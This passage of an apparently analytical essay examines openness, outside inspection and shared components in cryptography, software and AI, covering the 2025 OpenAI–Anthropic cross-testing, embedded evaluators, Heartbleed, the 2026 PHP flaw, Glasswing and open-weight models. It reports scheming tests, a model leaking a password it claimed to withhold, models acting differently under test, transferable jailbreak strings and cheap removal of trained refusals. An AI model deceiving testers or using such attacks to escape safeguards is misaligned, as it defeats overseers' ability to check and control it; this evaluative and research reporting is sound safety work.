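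The answer rules out the most specific suspicion about the curves, that the NSA used a technique requiring a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain roughly 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had only about a billion options, or 2³⁰. If a search needed 2⁷⁰ attempts to find one weak curve, a billion attempts would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding one. Nobody knows why the NSA skipped about half of the acceptable seeds the procedure yields, but Valsorda's estimate allows for that.

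So the curves were probably sound all along, and most specialists had trusted them, but the missing explanation still did harm. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) argues that such doubt "chips away at trust" in the systems that protect the internet. A sentence about the clock, written in 1997, would have prevented most of that doubt.

These cases suggest that publication helps only under certain conditions. Skilled people need a reason to look. The AES teams could improve their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher, Midnight Blue had a grant from a Dutch foundation, and Valsorda had organised a bounty of $12,288 for the origin of the seeds. Without such a reward, serious flaws can go unnoticed for years even in widely used open-source software. Inspectors also need to know why the designers made their choices, and that explanation was missing for both the Dual_EC constants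 and the curves. Someone must also have the power to reject a bad design. NIST turned down 14 of the 15 AES candidates, but Shumow and Ferguson had no way to make anyone drop Dual_EC, and it stayed in the standard for six more years.

### What there is to inspect in an AI model

Cryptographers can check the AES cipher step by step, since its designers chose every step and its specification is about 50 pages long. Researchers can't check an AI model this way, because nobody chose its individual weights and reading them reveals little about what the model will do. They can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but an inspector still has to rely mostly on the model's behavior in tests, records of its training, and the company's safeguards.

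Kerckhoffs's principle applies well to an AI model's safeguards but not to its weights. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons should be effective even if attackers know how it works. The weights are different because a model has no key. NIST could publish all of AES because each user keeps a separate key secret, whereas anyone who has a model's weights has its full capability.

The value of outside inspection depends on what inspectors may publish as well as what they may see. For 28 years manufacturers could study TETRA's ciphers under a confidentiality agreement, and either they didn't notice that TEA1 was weak or they didn't tell the public. Showing the model to chosen outsiders in confidence, as a compromise between openness and secrecy, could fail in the same way.

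AI companies replace their models within months, which would count in favour of secrecy in the numerical example above. But they reuse training methods and safeguards from one model to the next, so a flaw in those can last much longer than any single model.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The AES contestants had examined each other's work in public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results on the same day in August.

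OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, with some outer safeguards relaxed by both OpenAI and Anthropic so that they would not interfere. The Claude models were good at following the deploying business's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering. In one secret-keeping test, Opus 4 recognised that the user was trying to extract a password, then revealed it while explaining that it would not.

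Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports the results of Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warns against treating the results as a ranking. In one set of tests, it gave Claude the exact prompts that people had used to trick OpenAI's own models. This probably made Claude look better than it should have, since nobody had searched for prompts that would trick Claude in particular. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

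Much of what Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on, although some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered situations that OpenAI's own tests had not emphasised. All the models were already on the market, so nobody could use the results to decide whether to release them, and almost any researcher could have tested them through the public interface. The two companies mainly gave each other the use of private tests and relaxed some safeguards, but they did not give each other access to training records or unreleased models.

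OpenAI and Anthropic have not repeated the exercise, as far as the public knows. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a second agreement. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the deal reached the stage of formal contracts before the companies dropped it for unknown reasons.

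Ehsan suggests some obstacles, though there is no evidence that any of them ended the deal. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the answers it collects for distillation. A company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has a bigger legal problem if something goes wrong. The legal obstacle would weaken if every company had to accept such tests, because none could avoid a written record by refusing.

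### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

Independent evaluators have less to gain from a company's secrets than a rival does. Until recently they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it, and the risk depends heavily on how the company monitors it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

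After the break-in, both leading American developers promised evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had started work with this access, and that the company was also using SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Arrangement |
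|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | "Employee-like access"; METR publishes its assessments |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
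| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to critics in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Restricting contact with staff matters because staff often know about problems an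 outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The rules on publication are better than TETRA's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to describe the limits on Apollo's work an essential part of the deal. Readers may still be unable to check a conclusion, as with METR's redacted assessment of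 Anthropic, but they should learn that something is missing.

It is difficult to say which company gives evaluators more access. Anthropic promises more, but the evaluators at OpenAI have described their restrictions in more detail, and unpublished restrictions are easy to overlook. The evaluators' independence is also a concern. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the offer down, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

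The evaluators are skilled, have a reason to look and can ask the developers to explain their choices, but they have much less power to reject a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. An evaluator that discovers a serious fault can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public. Shumow and Ferguson were in roughly the same position in 2007.

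## Shared components: who maintains them, and what happens when they fail

Inspecting a system makes it safer only if somebody then repairs the faults inspectors find. When one company owns the system, that company is responsible for repairs. A component that thousands of companies use and none fully owns may have nobody with both the duty and the money to maintain it. Even if it is well maintained, a single fault can affect all its users at once.

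Software is full of shared components. A bank's website may be written in a free programming language, use a free encryption library and run on a free operating system, most of it the work of people the bank has never paid. Many AI companies similarly train their models with PyTorch, a free toolkit.

### Why upkeep goes unpaid

Suppose 10,000 companies use a free software library, and keeping it secure costs $1 million a year. This upkeep prevents break-ins that would cost each company $1,000 a year, or $10 million in total, so it is well worth its cost. But a company that paid the whole bill would spend $1 million to save itself $1,000. A small donation makes no more sense for the donor, because each dollar prevents $10 of damage spread across all 10,000 companies, which saves the donor only a tenth of a cent.

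If upkeep costs *c* and each of *n* users gains *g* from it, nobody will pay for it alone when *g* < *c*, even though the group should pay whenever *n* × *g* > *c*. The four developers in the earlier example of a shared safety test could have met and split the bill, but ten thousand companies can't easily do that, and many of them may not know they use the library.

One very large user can solve the problem. If a single company receives 15% of the benefit, upkeep saves it $1.5 million, so it will pay the whole $1 million while everyone else benefits without paying. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and it helps explain why the largest technology companies pay some of their engineers to work on free software.

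The gap between *c* and *n* × *g* can be very large. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion. If the software didn't exist and every company had to write its own replacement, the total cost would be about $8.8 trillion.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version that supported "heartbeats", short messages that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender supplies some text and states its length, and the other computer sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory.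 Sometimes that included passwords or the server's secret key.

Nobody reported the flaw in OpenSSL for two years, although anyone could read the code. Then an engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million sites were vulnerable, or 17.5% of those with certificates from a trusted authority. Within days, a thief used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

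Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. It earned more from contracts, but these were mostly for features the customers wanted, and nobody paid to have old code reviewed again. Unlike the AES contestants, OpenSSL's users had no competitive reason to look for flaws.

Later that month the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software. Thirteen backers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, pledged $3.9 million over three years, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. These backers were the large users in Olson's argument, and a joint fund let each give knowing that the others were giving too. But they came together only after a disaster had shown them where to send the money, and they had no similar guide to which component would fail next.

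### The PHP emergency of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's developers knew about one of its worst flaws for two years before they fixed it.

In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that budget constraints narrowed the audit's scope. While fixing a problem the auditors had found, a PHP developer noticed a separate bug that could make PHP corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at a particular moment.

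At the time, nobody could show how an attacker would exploit the flaw. The security team drafted several repairs, but one would have broken existing websites, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third needed changes to many add-ons written by other people. The team decided by consensus and feared picking the wrong repair, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

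On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an outsider could use the problem to take control of a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Fixing it became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and the release was planned for 22 October.

Details of the flaws leaked before the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, and that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early so that its customers could update promptly, released it before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study it. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier, because *PHP2Shell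 Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed updates. It is still unclear how much damage the flaws did. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that a wave of mass break-ins had largely been averted. Five days later, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that attackers were combining flaws to break into servers. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle because the precautions may be why so little happened.

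A fix also has to reach the people who need it. Greig reports a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions its developers no longer support. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched.

The Foundation's director is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contributors, according to *La fondation à but non lucratif qui s'occupe de PHP*. A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asked businesses that depend on PHP to help pay for its security.

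Somebody paid for an audit that led a developer to this flaw, so the case is not simply a repeat of Heartbleed, with too little money as the whole explanation. In 2024 PHP had too little expert time and no way to choose between imperfect repairs. The choice was hard because PHP has so many users that almost any change to its core would have broken something for some of them. The security team has since begun to let a majority decide. The formula above treats *c* as fixed, but in practice the cost of upkeep grows with the number of users.

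### When flaws become easier to find than to fix

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. This helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it.

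Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, Anthropic gave a chosen group of partners access so they could scan their own software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that there were about 50 partners at first. Anthropic kept the model's weights, so it could withdraw access from anyone who abused it. The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model, so the partners have to make their repairs quickly.

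Anthropic has also scanned open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what became of the flaws:

| Stage | Flaws at 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by a model and waiting for, or past, human review | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
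| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 flaws in the top row with an even lower number of repairs, 217. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and it isn't clear why the summary gives 629. Neither count should be compared with the top row, because nobody has told the maintainers about most of those flaws. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws they have been told about. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is right and some comes from misreading Anthropic's figures.

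A repair rate of 12 per cent is still low. Even if all 629 repairs came after April, the pace was about 90 a month, and at that rate the other 4,458 reported flaws would take four years to fix. Some of those flaws are recent, and some reports are probably wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. This shifts the work of checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service.

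A slow repair matters more when there is a deadline. People who find a flaw usually keep it private for about 90 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* explains, and then publish it so that users can protect themselves. PHP's team needed 71 days to repair two related flaws and worked through weekends towards the end. A volunteer who receives fifty reports in a month can't put that much work into each one.

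Maintainers with paid staff have done better. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, so the public count probably understates what Glasswing has achieved. Selective access helps organisations that can act on what they learn, but a small free project that many of them depend on may only receive a longer list of problems.

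In August 2026 Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to The Next Web (2026). The fund will pay for patches, tools that automate scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. These designs may matter most in the long run, because maintainers don't have to fix flaws that can't occur. The Atlantic Council recommends supporting the organizations that already fund open-source security, and wants AI companies to publish more about their scans. At the time of the Council's writing, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries.

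### One failure that hits everyone

Good upkeep makes a shared component fail less often, but each failure still affects every firm that relies on it. Suppose 100 firms each run their own system, with a 2% chance of failure in any year. On average, two firms have a system failure each year. If all the firms move to one shared, better-maintained system with a 1% chance of failure, the average falls to one.

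| | 100 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 87% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in the same year | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | About 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Whether the shared system is safer depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If a hundred failures do a hundred times the harm of one, sharing halves the harm. But harm can grow faster than that, because ambulances can go to another hospital when one hospital's computers fail, but not when every hospital's computers do. If harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail in a year, the shared system does about 17 times as much harm on average as the separate ones. It would then be safer only if it failed less than once in 1,700 years.

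Real systems are usually somewhere between fully separate and fully shared, and reliability engineers have a simple way to describe this. Let *Q* be the chance that a single component fails, and let β (the "beta factor") be the share of its failures that come from a cause which disables every copy at once, such as a design error or a flood. If a plant has *n* copies and needs only one to work, the chance that it loses all of them is approximately

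β × *Q* + [(1 − β) × *Q*]ⁿ

Suppose each copy fails 2% of the time (*Q*). With two copies and no common causes, both fail 0.04% of the time. If 10% of each copy's failures (β) come from a cause that disables every copy, both fail 0.23% of the time, almost six times as often. A third copy lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.20%, and more copies can't bring it below β × *Q*, which is 0.2%. When common causes account for most joint failures, another identical backup adds almost no protection, and the money is better spent on making the copies less alike.

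### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of a break-in. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing a new kind of attack. The software expected 20 pieces of information, but the file called for 21. When the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started.

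CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

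Customers pay for the same feature that caused the outage. When CrowdStrike sees a new attack on one customer, it can protect all the others within minutes. Without that, each security team would have to discover the attack on its own, like the airlines that didn't share their reports. Nobody knows how many break-ins shared protection has prevented, so it is hard to say whether customers have benefited overall. I would be surprised if giving it up were the right response, and most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed.

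CrowdStrike could have kept most of the benefit at much less risk. It had relied on a faulty automatic check and sent the file to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the computers and waited an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000. It has since begun to release such files in stages and to let customers choose how early they receive them.

### Corrosion in France's reactors

France built 54 of its reactors between 1977 and 1993 in a few standard designs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs*, compared French and American reactors and found that builders learned to build more cheaply when they repeated the same model, while experience with other models didn't help. Standard reactors can also share spare parts and training, and a lesson from one applies to others of the same design.

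In late 2021, engineers inspecting a reactor at Civaux found cracks in pipes that would carry cooling water to the core in an emergency. The cause was a form of corrosion that nobody had expected there. The operator, EDF, shut the other three reactors of the same series and soon found cracks in a reactor of another series. The inspectors eventually judged 16 of France's 56 reactors to be the most susceptible, and thought the pipes' layout was largely to blame.

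At the low point in August 2022, 32 reactors were shut down, some because of the corrosion and others for ordinary maintenance. EDF's nuclear output for the year fell by 23%, to 279 terawatt-hours, the lowest since 1988. For the first time in over 40 years, France imported more electricity than it exported, in the middle of a European gas crisis.

No one was hurt, and standardisation helped with the response. Once EDF had found the cracks in one reactor, it knew where to look in the others and could plan one repair for a whole series. A difference in design also limited the damage, since the 32 oldest reactors have a different pipe layout and were barely affected. If all 56 had been built to the newest plan, France could have lost most of its electricity supply at once.

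### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Two systems can share a weakness without sharing a component. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. The programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of a million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

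AI models have more in common than those students did. They learn from much the same text, by similar methods, and sometimes from one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions had four options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when from different companies.

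Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to deal with the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right. The basic correction is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 94%, the score is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The researchers' measure also counts whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. By that measure, too, errors became more alike as models became more capable.

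Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' ability. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two were less alike, because each had knowledge the other lacked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model makes an error in 5% of its answers. An excellent checker from the same company shares many of the model's blind spots, so it misses 40% of these errors. A checker from elsewhere is weaker overall but misses only 25% of them. The first checker leaves uncaught errors in 2% of all answers, and the second leaves them in 1.25%. Using both reduces this to 0.5% if their misses are unrelated. In practice, it is hard to find out what a checker misses, because nobody has a list of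 the errors that every model overlooks.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions for their main comparisons, and the models they tested are now old. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* and found a similar overlap. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, almost all the answers described it as a river or a weaver. Repeating a metaphor isn't a safety failure, but the result suggests that the overlap isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

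Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of text that made small open-weight models ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models. Their best method worked up to 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2% of the time on Claude 2. One likely reason for the gap is that some of the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks therefore seem to transfer better between models related in this way, and in 2023 at least, a buyer who used models from two companies would have had some protection.

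### What diversity costs

Suppose the 100 firms with one shared system split into two groups of 50, each with its own system. Each system now gets less money and fewer experts, so its chance of failing in a given year is 1.2% instead of 1%. If 10% of each system's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, the chance that all 100 firms fail in the same year drops from 1% to about 0.13%. But the chance that at least 50 fail rises from 1% to about 2.3%. The split is worth making if society can cope with losing half the firms but not all of them.

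Airbus uses separate development for the computers that control its aircraft. The A320 has two kinds, from different manufacturers, with different processors and separately written software. If one kind fails, the pilots can keep flying. Airbus has to pay for two development programmes and keep both up to date, but losing all the flight computers mid-flight could kill everyone on board.

Diversity is harder to justify where maintenance is already underfunded. Only a few people understand PHP's core well enough to repair it. If half of the world's websites and half of those people moved to a rival language, a flaw would reach fewer sites, but each language would probably have more flaws and slower repairs. For most free software, it seems better to fund the maintenance of one good component before paying for a second.

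Two cheaper protections are releasing updates in stages, which limits how many users a bad one can reach, and practising work on paper, so that a hospital can get through a day without computers. But staged releases only catch faults that show up quickly. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and the French cracks for longer, so a trial period of a few hours or weeks would not have revealed either. A mistake shared by several AI models could take just as long to find, because people have no reason to recheck an answer that every checker has approved.

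## When shared knowledge reaches people who would misuse it

A fault in a shared component can do harm even if everyone who uses it means well. Sharing also creates a risk of deliberate misuse, because a developer that publishes something can't choose who receives it.

If a company shares a dangerous finding with five rivals, it knows who has the finding, can bind them by contract, and can stop sending more if one of them breaks the rules. It gives up all of this control if it publishes the finding, and for AI the loss is greatest when a company releases a model's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what a developer can do only while it controls access to the model: watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model.

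Filters that check each request run on the company's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads a model. The download does include the model's trained refusals, but users can cheaply remove them, as Özcan and colleagues warned. Copies can then run on private computers where nobody can monitor them.

The same features make open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to a supplier, and a business can rely on a model that no company can alter or discontinue. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

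### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between the things an AI project can be open about, because they don't all have the same effects.

| What a project is open about | Bostrom's view of the long-run effect |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Good, as long as little else leaks out with them |
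| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, since rivals who expect to gain from a project's success have less reason to race against it |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
| Source code, algorithms and scientific findings | Worrying late in a race, because more developers would be close to the lead, though a small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits |

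Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short run, because software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy and publishing them spreads their benefits. Over a longer period, a rule forcing every company to publish might reduce investment in research, since companies would profit less from their discoveries. They would still have some incentive to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a short head start, and because talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom didn't know whether such a rule would speed up AI progress or slow it down, but guessed that one laboratory choosing to be more open would speed it up slightly.

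Bostrom asked how openness would affect two long-run problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. The main danger concerns the first. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop and build it. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer that stops for six months will be overtaken, perhaps by someone less careful. Gan's model reaches the opposite conclusion, that publishing every finding immediately slows a race, because it assumes that nobody can pull ahead.

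Bostrom also considered the possibility that a technology will at some stage make attack much easier than defence. The more independent groups have such a technology, the more likely one of them is to use it destructively. In a world with many AI systems, the others might keep any single one in check, but systems built from the same published code could all contain the same flaw.

Outsiders may, however, improve safety more than they improve capability. Developers get clear feedback when a system can't do something, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so a second opinion helps them more with safety. Outsiders could give that opinion without seeing everything. Bostrom favoured partial openness that lets them contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

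Bostrom expected differences in computing power to keep some developers ahead of others even if they all had the same algorithms. Releasing a model's weights removes much of the computing barrier for anyone who only wants to use the model, because the expensive computing was done to produce the weights.

### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI began in 2015 with the opposite worry, that a few people would control AI and everyone else would be defenceless. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The idea divided people who worked on AI safety. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many of them were justifiably afraid of concentrated power.

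Bostrom pointed out that a project could publish freely while advanced AI was far off and stop when it was near. This would bring the early benefits of openness with little long-term downside. But if a project can stop publishing at any time, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the most powerful systems, and sharing those systems was the reason for being open.

OpenAI did roughly what Bostrom described. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong." OpenAI did release two open-weight models in August 2025,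 though they were weaker than its best models.

A company that keeps its model weights private can charge for every use, so its safety argument for withholding them also serves its business. Releasing weights can also be profitable. When demand for Kimi K3 exceeded the computing capacity of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, the company planned to publish the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this would let the model spread by running on other organisations' machines.

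### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index of ability for this, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used the group's own index. AISI measured cybersecurity skills, and so did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

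| Ability tested, and date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, January to May | Average of the best models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, July | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

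The lag between closed and open-weight models grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. All the estimates start from the public release of the closed model, so they exclude the time the company spent using it privately beforehand.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers have prepared their models, deliberately or not, for the public questions.

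For someone defending a computer network, what the downloadable models can do matters more than the lag. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack alone. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well on three newer ranges as a closed model from June. The lag had hardly changed since July, but the frontier had advanced so quickly in the spring that an open-weight model with the same lag was much more capable.

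The ranges have no human defenders and fewer protections than a well-run company, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a bank. Cost may also matter to attackers. In July, AISI estimated that a long run on a range cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

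Releasing weights would be much safer if developers could build protections that nobody could remove by retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do this by repeatedly simulating attempts to retrain a model and adjusting it until its protections held. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then showed that modest changes to the retraining could defeat such protections. Attackers can keep trying new methods on a downloaded copy, which the developer can no longer update.

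Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of some fairly small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But such a model can still use hazardous information that someone includes in a request.

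Moonshot tried something similar with hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept ordinary programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of turning known flaws into working attacks, a version trained with that material succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the released version succeeded 81.0% of the time.

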